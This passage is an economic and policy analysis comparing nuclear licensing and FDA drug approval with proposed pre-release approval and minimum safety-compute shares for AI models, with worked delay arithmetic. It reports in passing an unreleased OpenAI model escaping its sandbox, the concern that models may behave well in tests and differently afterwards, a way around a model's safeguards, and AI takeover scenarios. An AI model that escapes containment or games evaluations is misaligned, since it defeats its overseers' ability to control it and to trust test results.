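The contrast with coal is weaker than it looks. The coal estimate is consistent with anything from a 16% fall in cost to a 27% rise, a range that includes the nuclear result. Utilities had finished all the coal plants by 1978 but were still completing many of the reactors in the 1980s. Benson also had no direct measure of opposition to each plant, and the number of environmental groups in a state did not clearly predict costs.

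Benson's later study, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), covered reactors around the world. Where regional governments had one standard deviation more power, reactors took about 9.5% longer to build, or eight months for a typical large one. The relationship disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model, so differences in design might explain the longer construction times. However, many models exist in only one country, which leaves little to compare.

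These studies measure cost and building time, and neither tests whether opposition reduced orders. States can reduce orders directly by restricting new reactors, and Pielke counts sixteen that have done so since the 1970s. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban because it rested on economic grounds, not safety. Benson doubts that the ban prevented many plants, because orders were disappearing across the country. But San Diego Gas & Electric lobbied for an exemption, so at least one utility still wanted to build.

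### Federal licensing and the price of delay

Slow licensing alone does not seem to have been enough to stop reactor orders. The Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971 forced regulators to redo their environmental reviews, yet utilities placed 38 orders in 1972 and a record 42 in 1973. Pielke writes that the ruling halted all nuclear licensing for eighteen months, but according to official counts, regulators issued eight construction permits and six full-power licences in 1972.

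Utilities stopped ordering reactors even though they could still get permits. From 1975 to 1978 regulators issued 46 construction permits, while utilities ordered only 13 reactors. Licensing could still have discouraged orders by making plants more expensive. By the mid-1970s utilities had finished some of the large reactors begun in the 1960s, and knew that these had cost about twice as much as expected. But costs had been rising for years, so a sudden drop in expected demand for electricity better explains why orders fell by 86% between 1974 and 1975.

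Slow licensing also did more damage once demand weakened and interest rates rose. Suppose a utility has spent $1.5 billion on a plant when a licensing dispute delays it by a year. At 5% interest the delay costs $75 million, and at 15% it costs $225 million. The utility has to recover this money from its customers. If its sales grow by 7% a year, they nearly double in ten years, but at 3% they grow by only a third. The higher interest rate triples the cost, and the slower growth leaves about 32% fewer kilowatt-hours to spread it over, so the delay adds

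3 × (1.97 / 1.34) ≈ 4.4

times as much to the price of each kilowatt-hour. Part of a 15% interest rate only compensates lenders for inflation, so the real increase is smaller, but the utility still has to find the cash.

Utilities may also welcome a delay when demand is weak, and Koomey thinks some slowed construction themselves. Long building times are therefore partly due to low demand, which makes it even harder to work out how much delay licensing caused.

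Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever determine exactly how much each cause contributed, but they are convinced that the other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders, and the record supports them. It is much less clear how the effect of slower demand compares with that of all the safety rules, including those from before 1979. Slower demand best explains why orders collapsed when they did, while the rules helped make reactors too expensive to be attractive when utilities needed new plants again.

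A year's delay also costs a company far less before construction than after the plant is finished, because the company has spent less money on which to pay interest. Pielke estimates that each extra year of review before construction adds $700 million to a $10 billion project, at 7% interest, but this estimate includes interest on money the company hasn't spent yet. If it has spent $100 million, the interest is $7 million a year. Waiting has other costs, such as lost revenue.

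### The reforms of 2024–26

The combined licence of 1989 was an earlier attempt to simplify licensing. Companies had applied to build 28 reactors under it by the end of 2011, according to the federal statistical notes in *Nuclear Energy*. Only Vogtle 3 and 4 have been finished. They began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024 (Dalton 2025, *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*). A simpler process was not enough to bring back large-scale construction while gas was cheap and reactors were expensive.

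The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some NRC fees. Pielke puts the fees for a combined licence at $50–100 million, at most 1% of the cost of a $10 billion plant. Lower fees should therefore matter mainly for small reactors and new companies.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to meet much tighter deadlines and set clearer limits on design changes during construction. The limits could save more money than the deadlines because these changes, known as backfits, are so expensive. Pielke points out that Congress has not written the limits into law, so a later administration could drop them, and a company planning a ten-year project can't rely on them.

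The first major change to reactor rules under the order became final in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It lets companies support an application with test data from reactors sponsored by the Energy Department or the military. The NRC has also proposed a much larger, 553-page overhaul, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

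The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. One allows TVA to build a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The review took 14 months, four months less than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). TVA already had a permit certifying that the site was suitable, so there was less to review. Another permit, from November, covers four reactors at Long Mott in Texas, which will mainly supply steam to a Dow chemical plant. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) reports that the NRC kept to its 18-month schedule. The new reviews are nearly as fast as the 1966 average of 13 months.

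It is not yet clear that faster permits lead to more reactors. When TVA received its permit for Clinch River in September, it had not set a construction date and was still negotiating over who would share the cost. Its interim chief executive said the priority was to keep local customers from paying for "first‑of‑a‑kind technology" that benefits the whole country. Money seems to be a bigger obstacle there than permission. The Long Mott permit was less than a month old in early December, too recent to judge.

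Both projects also need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel. This is the two-step process that the 1989 reform was meant to replace, and it means an expensive dispute could still arise over a finished plant.

Even if construction follows, it will be hard to credit the reforms alone. Utilities and technology companies are rushing to find new sources of electricity because demand is rising fast, as Rowe (2026) notes in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*. Long Mott also has federal support, according to the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026). Demand growth fell as rules tightened in the 1970s, and both trends have reversed in the 2020s, so it will again be hard to separate the effects of demand and regulation.

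### Whether faster reviews are still safe

The main safety objection is that pressure to approve reactors quickly could weaken the NRC's independence. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the executive order tells the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated the industry. The new rule on test data raises a similar concern because some of the evidence will come from departments that sponsor the reactors.

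The NRC also announced a rule in November 2026 that limits the independent advisory committee on reactor safety to reviewing new designs and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). With fewer applications to review, the committee has fewer chances to notice a problem that NRC staff considered routine.

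NRC chairman Ho Nieh replies that the change focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and that the recent permits prove the agency can do rigorous reviews on predictable schedules. The committee's own chairman supports the rule. Companies that use government test data must still meet every NRC requirement and identify any differences between the test reactor and the one they want to build.

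These are reasonable safeguards, and a slow review isn't necessarily careful, but meeting a deadline proves only that the review was fast. Long Mott is the first reactor with a pebble-bed core that the NRC has approved, so the agency has less experience to draw on than with a conventional design. The medical-device evidence also supports lighter rules for familiar products much more than for new ones. If hurried reviewers miss a flaw, the company may have to fix it after construction has begun, when changes cost the most.

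## What the record suggests about approving AI models before release

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering requiring approval for advanced AI models before release. Companies would have to show that their models were "proven safe", he said, "just like an FDA drug". Neil Chilson, a longstanding critic of AI licensing, quotes the remark in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control. He also quotes the reply from Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, who promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

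President Trump signed a much weaker measure on 2 June. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order states that nothing in its section on the scheme authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This restrains the agencies but not Congress, whose help a president would probably need anyway to make vetting compulsory. In a May discussion on Lawfare, the former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed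 why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to do so.

The administration forced two models off the market that same month without any licensing law. Ball tells the story in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. Anthropic had released Fable, a commercial version of its powerful Mythos model. Officials learned of a way around some of Fable's safeguards and demanded that the company withdraw it. When Anthropic did not, the government used export controls to bar everyone except "U.S. persons" from both models. Anthropic could not check who its users were, so it had to take the models offline for everybody. (It was selling a newer version of Fable by December.)

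Ball concludes that, in practice, leading developers now need the government's explicit approval. He does not want an FDA for AI, but he points out that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in law, must explain its refusals in writing, and faces appeals. He acknowledges that much of what passed between Anthropic and the officials remains unclear. Still, the episode is a good reason to compare a formal approval requirement with the informal one companies already face, rather than with complete freedom to release.

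On 29 September the White House announced an accord with six AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company can therefore meet all its commitments and still release a model before anyone has audited it.

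### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI models, like airplanes, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these more dangerous. Amodei also wants faster drug approval, because he expects AI to produce better drugs, and more of them than regulators can handle.

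Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) is milder than the comparison with airplanes suggests. It would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. It offers lawmakers a range of options for the power to block unsafe models. An agency that found a violation could seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first.

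Under Anthropic's plan, a developer in good standing, unlike a drug company, would not have to wait for permission to release its product. The closest precedent in drug law may be the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let the government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. The delays that followed the 1962 amendments are therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic's plan would slow innovation, though they are relevant to Hassett's. OpenAI had proposed an even weaker plan, in which an evaluator would have no power to block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

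### Lessons that critics and supporters draw from drugs

Chilson argues that the FDA's caution has killed people, and that officials are blamed when a drug does harm but not when patients die waiting for one. His main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the agency approved three years after it became available in Europe. He cites estimates that this and related delays killed thousands of people a year. He overstates the delay for angina, dating the drug's approval for that use to 1978, while Wardell and Lasagna put it at 1973. He also describes a 1988 protest where more than 1,000 people gathered outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental AIDS treatments.

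That incentive is real, and late approval of an important drug can lead to many deaths. But Chilson chose propranolol with hindsight. Reviewers in the 1960s had to judge it without knowing how well it would turn out, and they used the same procedure to judge useless and dangerous drugs. The net harm of requiring approval is the average effect of delaying every product reviewed, minus the harm the rejected products would have caused.

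Chilson expects society to lose more from a delayed AI model than from a delayed drug, because the model could help with anything from reading medical scans to finding security flaws. This is plausible, but a general-purpose model can also do more kinds of harm, including to people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and may have a serious disease to weigh it against. Peltzman's method, which adds up what buyers gain and lose, therefore suits medicines but would leave out most of the danger that Amodei wants to prevent. Reactors are a better comparison for that danger because an accident threatens the neighbours. Delay can hurt third parties too, since a model that finds security flaws is useful for fixing them. The June order is meant to limit this harm by helping trusted partners, including those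 protecting critical infrastructure, get models early.

Chilson's warning that approval favours large companies has better support in the drug record, where Thomas found that small firms suffered most. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by exempting small developers. Its rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. However, a small company could then build something dangerous without testing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall. Chilson also argues that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment, an obstacle that neither drugs nor reactors faced.

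The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes a more favourable view of the agency. Drug companies studied how their products worked because they could not sell them without evidence, and the institute thinks a similar requirement could make AI less opaque. It also argues that a regulator has the most power before release, when the company wants its approval. A rich company can treat later fines as a routine expense.

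*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study those drugs after approval.

AI Now does not take a position on creating a new agency, and it acknowledges that FDA rules have hindered competition. It thinks FDA-style review would work best for particular applications of AI, such as a tool for diagnosing disease. Nobody can list in advance all the possible harms of the general-purpose model underneath. Chilson makes much the same objection. Amodei's proposal avoids part of the problem, because an evaluator would judge only four dangers instead of every possible use.

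### Why an AI model is harder to approve than a drug

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power of veto. They examine the conditions that make it workable and find that AI lacks several of them. They take no position on whether approval regulation has been good for medicine.

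| | Drug | Reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator reviews | A fixed molecule | One plant on one site | Software that people can modify after release |
| Evidence about harm | Trials and decades of data on side effects | Analysis of possible accidents | Few established signs of catastrophic risk |
| Danger before approval | Mostly to trial volunteers | Little until the fuel is loaded | The developer can already use it, and others may steal it |
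| Who bears the harm | Mostly patients | Mostly people nearby | Potentially anyone |
| What the company loses by waiting | Patent life | Interest on money already spent | Its lead over competitors |

Developers and users can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. The regulator would face an enormous number of applications if every such change required a new approval, but if none did, an approved model could become one that nobody had tested.

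It is also unclear what would count as proof of safety. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in a fraction p of its uses. To be 95% confident that p is below some limit, a tester who sees no failures needs about

n = 3 / p

independent trials, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. No drug company could enrol that many patients, but a computer can run a model three million times, which is a real advantage for AI. The formula works only if the tests resemble actual use. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In that case a million more tests would add little. They also note that stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis missed the danger because nobody had included a severe enough fall in house prices.

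Regulators would also need to know what tests a company had run. American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Carpenter and Ezell consider these obstacles serious but not permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop and relied heavily on advances in statistics and pharmacology. Carpenter suggests in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so governments could learn by trying them. The nuclear case is a reason for some caution, because American suppliers and skilled workers did not return when licensing became simpler.

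### Review time and the life of a model

Chilson points out that a drug takes 10–15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10–15 months. A 27-month review, the FDA's average in the late 1960s, would outlast the model's commercial life. The 30 days in the June order would take up 7–10% of that life, and the 90 days in the May draft 20–30%.

Those percentages overstate the loss if every developer faces the same review. Delay reduces a drug company's sales because its patent expires on a fixed date, whereas an AI model usually loses its market when a better one appears. Suppose companies finish a new generation of models every 12 months and a regulator takes three months to review each model. The models come out in months 3, 15 and 27 instead of 0, 12 and 24, so each still has 12 months before the next arrives. Customers get every model three months later, which may be a serious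 drawback, but the developers lose little. If only one company has to wait, it can lose three of its 12 months in the lead to rivals.

Most of the delay from requiring approval before release may come from the testing before the review. Carpenter and Ezell make this point about drugs, and Wardell's figures support it. AI tests don't have to wait for a disease to progress, so they could be much faster. But if the law required proof of safety and nobody could say what would count as proof, a developer might have to keep testing indefinitely. A deadline after which the company may release the model, like the one in the 1938 drug law, would limit the delay, but it would also let through some models that the regulator had not finished checking.

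### Changing rules and foreign developers

Late changes to the rules should usually cost less for AI than for reactors, where crews had to tear out finished work. A developer can often add filters, monitoring or further training to a finished model. OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of how long this takes. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might be able to carry out especially dangerous cyberattacks. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed this and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Astra was on the market by 11 September. OpenAI may have started on the safeguards earlier, so these dates don't show how long they took to build, but the final steps took only weeks.

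A rule about how companies train models would be more like a reactor backfit. If a regulator banned a training method after a company had used it, the company might have to repeat much of the work.

Foreign competition matters more for AI than it did for nuclear power, since no American utility could avoid the rules by building its plant in France. Drug companies could move work abroad, and large ones did so with many of their first human tests. Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with weaker rules to attract AI laboratories and data centres. An American approval requirement would then protect Americans less, because a dangerous model developed abroad can still harm them.

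The United States could require approval for any model sold there, as the FDA does for drugs. This would treat domestic and foreign developers alike, though it would not stop people from downloading a foreign model. A rule for American developers alone would put them at a disadvantage, but countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation, once less strict than American, moved towards the American standard and may now be stricter. That took decades, while AI companies release new models every few months.

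### Why a gate on release may barely slow research

An AI company can use an unreleased model immediately, including for research on its successor. By contrast, a drug company cannot profit from an unapproved drug kept in the laboratory, and a utility gets no electricity from an unlicensed reactor. A rule that only delays release therefore lets an AI company keep using its best model, along with its researchers and computers.

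Delaying a model's release mainly costs the company money. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $400 million a month and a review delays it by three months. The company loses or postpones $1.2 billion, equal to 6% of a $20 billion annual research budget. It might cover part of that by borrowing. It would also miss three months of learning from its customers. A review process that often refused approval could do much more damage by lowering expected returns, as the 1962 amendments may have done for drugs.

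Delaying a release could even speed up research for a while, because serving customers takes computing power that a company could use for training. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computers.

The record of lost drugs and cancelled reactors is therefore weak evidence that a short delay before release would slow AI research. For the same reason, requiring approval before release would do little for people who want research to slow down, and it would not cover dangers inside the laboratory. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, which no rule about release would have prevented.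 An approval requirement could also widen the gap between the models companies have and the models the public knows about, unless someone outside the company examined them earlier.

Some proposals would also apply to models that have not been released. Under Anthropic's proposal, the six-monthly reports would cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that companies should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It concedes that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If a regulator had to approve the documents, the requirement would resemble a reactor's construction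 permit and could slow research directly.

### What OpenAI's delays can show

OpenAI has twice slowed its own work for safety reasons in 2026. In August, after the escape, it paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, as Heath reports. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

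The August pause stopped training, so it slowed research. The September decision kept one model from customers, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (November 2026). Customers may have waited only a month or so longer for a new model, which fits the argument that blocking a release does little to stop the next model. Nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner GPT-6.2 would have arrived otherwise.

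This is direct evidence that safety checks can delay an AI model, and that a developer can fail its own tests. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a legal requirement. OpenAI chose its own standards and could have waived them, and a company is more likely to hold back a model when waiting does it little harm. OpenAI was also short of computing power that autumn, which gave it another reason not to rush. It also benefits from looking responsible, so it has reason to attribute a delay to safety.

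As with drug testing after 1962, a mandate would add nothing to delays that companies would choose anyway. Any extra delay, and most of the benefit, would come from models that a company wanted to release and a regulator did not. A mandate would also apply to competitors, unlike a company's own decision to wait. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A company worried about losing its lead might accept a longer delay if everyone else had to wait too, so the industry may tolerate more delay than what OpenAI did on its own suggests.

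## How much a compulsory safety share would slow AI capabilities

A minimum safety share requires a developer to devote at least a set fraction of its research resources to safety. Unlike a rule about release, it slows research directly, because it takes computing power or researchers away from making models more capable. But it can't directly take away more than the required share. A developer with 1,000 units of research compute and a 20% safety share must put 200 units into safety and can use the other 800 however it likes. Even if the safety work turns out to be useless, capabilities research loses at most 200 units.

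An approval gate has no such ceiling, because an unsatisfied regulator can keep asking for more evidence, as the FDA did with Squibb's aspirin trial. The drawback of a safety share is that it requires spending but not results. A developer could comply by running 200 units of pointless experiments, whereas a drug company has to show that its drug works.

### Drugs, reactors and safety shares on one scale

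With a fixed budget, a cost multiplier of m cuts output to 1/m of its earlier level. Diverting a share s of the budget to something else cuts it to 1 − s. The two losses are equal when

s = 1 − 1/m

| Evidence | Cost multiplier | Equivalent share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 amendments, low estimate | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1962 amendments, high estimate | 2.3 | 57% |
| American reactors finished after Three Mile Island, compared with those finished before | 2.8 | 64% |

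This illustrative arithmetic assumes a fixed budget, but drug companies and utilities could change theirs. The drug figures come from the comparison with British laboratories. The reactor figure is only a before-and-after ratio, and much of the change had causes other than regulation. The estimates that allow for some of those causes, 1.3 and 1.7, correspond to safety shares of 23% and 41%.

The formula also converts a safety share into a cost multiplier. A 20% share has the same effect as multiplying the cost of each unit of progress by 1.25, and a share of one third has the same effect as multiplying it by 1.5. Even the low estimate for the drug law is equivalent to a share of more than 40%. The direct cost of a 20% share is therefore not enough reason to expect it to slow AI as much as the 1962 amendments slowed drug innovation.

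### Proposed shares and current spending

In October 2023, prominent researchers, including three Turing Award winners, called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, 2023). OpenAI had already promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, according to ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). That memo argues for tax incentives for safety research, which would let each company decide how much to spend.

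More recently, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) suggested in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach a score of 205 on an index of capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd chose 25% because, at the low end, safety makes up 20–30% of the capital cost of many nuclear plants. By the formula above, a quarter is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.33, lower than the factor of 1.5 to 2 by which safety rules probably raised reactor costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. In any case, the cost of making a known type of reactor safe is weak evidence of how much research it takes to make a new kind of AI safe.

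Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down.

Accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-led research. PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026) describes it as the share of that AI-led research devoted to safety, which would mean that safety made up a larger share of AI agents' work than of the company's work as a whole.

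A 6% share is a substantial amount of money. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research, and less than a third went to serving customers. If research took 70% of the bill and safety took 6% of that, Anthropic spent about $370 million on safety compute in six months. A 20% share would have required about $1.25 billion. The estimate is rough because it applies one week's figure to half a year.

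Outsiders have tried to measure AI companies' safety efforts from the research those companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind based on their titles. It found that the share of publications about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so these shares are a poor guide to spending. The count also missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog.

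Models of the industry use numbers similar to Anthropic's. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses an example company that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research and 4% into other research, so other research gets about 6% of the research compute. A starting share of 5% is therefore reasonable for a calculation, although other developers may spend more or less.

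### From a safety share to months of delay

Suppose that the pace of progress varies with the resources spent on capabilities, raised to the power b. If a developer raises its safety share from s₀ to s₁ and its total research resources stay the same, its pace changes by a factor of

((1 − s₁) / (1 − s₀))^b

The exponent b describes how strongly progress responds to resources. With half the resources, a company makes half as much progress if b is 1 and 71% as much if b is 0.5. A value below 1 is plausible because a company with less compute would drop its least promising experiments first, and researchers on large teams duplicate some of each other's work.

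Going from 5% to 20% reduces capabilities resources from 95% of the research total to 80%. With b = 1 the pace falls to

0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84

of what it was, and with b = 0.5 it falls to the square root of that, or about 0.92. Progress that would have taken 12 months then takes 12/0.842 ≈ 14.3 months in the first case and 12/0.918 ≈ 13.1 months in the second.

| Safety share, up from 5% | Delay to a year's progress if b = 0.5 | Delay if b = 1 |
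|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 25% | 1.5 months | 3.2 months |
| One third | 2.3 months | 5.1 months |
| 57%, the equivalent of a cost multiplier of 2.3 | 5.7 months | 14.2 months |

The table treats each developer's resources as constant, but they are growing very fast. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At Anthropic's rate, a developer that moves from 5% to 20% needs only

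12 × log(0.95 / 0.80) / log(4) ≈ 1.5 months

of growth to get its capabilities budget back to where it would have been. From then on it follows its old path about a month and a half late. The delay approaches 1.5 months and stops there, however long the rule lasts, and b affects only how quickly it gets there. At OpenAI's rate the limit is about 1.9 months. If growth in compute slowed, the limit would rise, and if growth stopped, the delays in the table would add up year after year.

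The same formula roughly reproduces a published estimate for a much stricter rule. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities research rather than setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that a cap of 15% of all compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. For a cut from 64% to 15% at fourfold annual growth, the formula gives a maximum delay of 12.6 months. Larsen and Dean may have used a different method, but the comparison shows that a 20% safety share is much weaker than proposals meant to slow AI substantially. They think even a year is probably too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

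A short delay can still matter if progress speeds up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models an 18-month period in which the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the start, because the AI models doing the research have improved. A one-month lag is therefore a much larger gap in capability at the end of the period than at the start.

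### Whether compute or researchers limit progress

Nobody seems to have measured b directly for frontier AI research. Gan assumes it is 0.5. The closest evidence concerns a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which describes how easily a company can replace one with the other. Extra researchers can make up for missing compute when this elasticity is high, but when it is close to zero, neither is much use without the other.

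*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity with two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. The alternative model, which accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments on the largest AI models, gave an elasticity of about zero. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

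This difference affects how the rule should be written. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is zero and compute is the scarce input, a developer that loses 16% of its capabilities compute loses about 16% of its progress, and hiring will not help. If the rule covered only staff, the developer could move some researchers into safety with almost no loss of capabilities progress, because they had been waiting for compute. If researchers were the scarce input, a staff rule would slow capabilities more than a compute rule.

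Reports from the companies suggest that compute is becoming the scarcer input. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Those agents run on compute, so adding research effort increasingly requires more chips.

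Anthropic's chief science officer attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These views are compatible because companies find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. A developer could therefore give 20% of its research compute to safety without shrinking its largest training runs. It would have to run fewer experiments, but if it dropped the least useful ones, b would be well below 1.

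The slowdown from a safety share would also be small compared with the recent acceleration. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rule that cut the pace to 0.84 of its current level would still leave it about 1.7 times as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

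### Where the extra safety compute comes from

A developer could meet a minimum safety share of all compute by serving fewer customers, so such a rule could work quite differently from a minimum share of research compute. In Gan's baseline, capabilities research gets 50% of a developer's compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. With b = 0.5, how much a 20% rule slows capabilities depends heavily on whether it applies to all compute or only to research compute.

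| Rule | Compute left for capabilities research | Pace | Delay to a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of research compute | 44% | 0.94 | 0.8 months |
| 20% of all compute, taken from capabilities research | 35% | 0.84 | 2.3 months |
| 20% of all compute, taken from customers | 50% | 1 | None |

The rule in the last row takes a third of customers' compute and doesn't slow capabilities at all. That may be the best option for someone who wants safer AI without slower progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to slow progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to slow American developers. According to Gan's summary, these include a minimum share of compute for customers as well as one for safety research, so that at least some of the compute for safety would have to come from capabilities research.

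Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from research, by how much risk each removes for a given loss of services to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from research delays better models and the day when customers can use the research compute. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they can eventually use most of the research compute. But a developer with a large research budget can give up some of it with little delay, and Gan finds that research becomes the better source once its share of compute passes 64%. In one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

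In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, diverting 11.5% of customers' services over the period to safety work, concentrated early on, cuts the chance to 51%. Allowing cuts to capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. Both the 75% and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the trade-off rather than predict the benefit of a real rule. They do suggest that a safety share could be worth having even if it did not slow capabilities.

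A company could meet the safety share by cutting capabilities research or by serving fewer customers, and it is uncertain which it would choose. A company worried about its rivals would try to protect its research, but serving fewer customers would reduce the revenue that pays for the next year's chips.

### What would break the estimate

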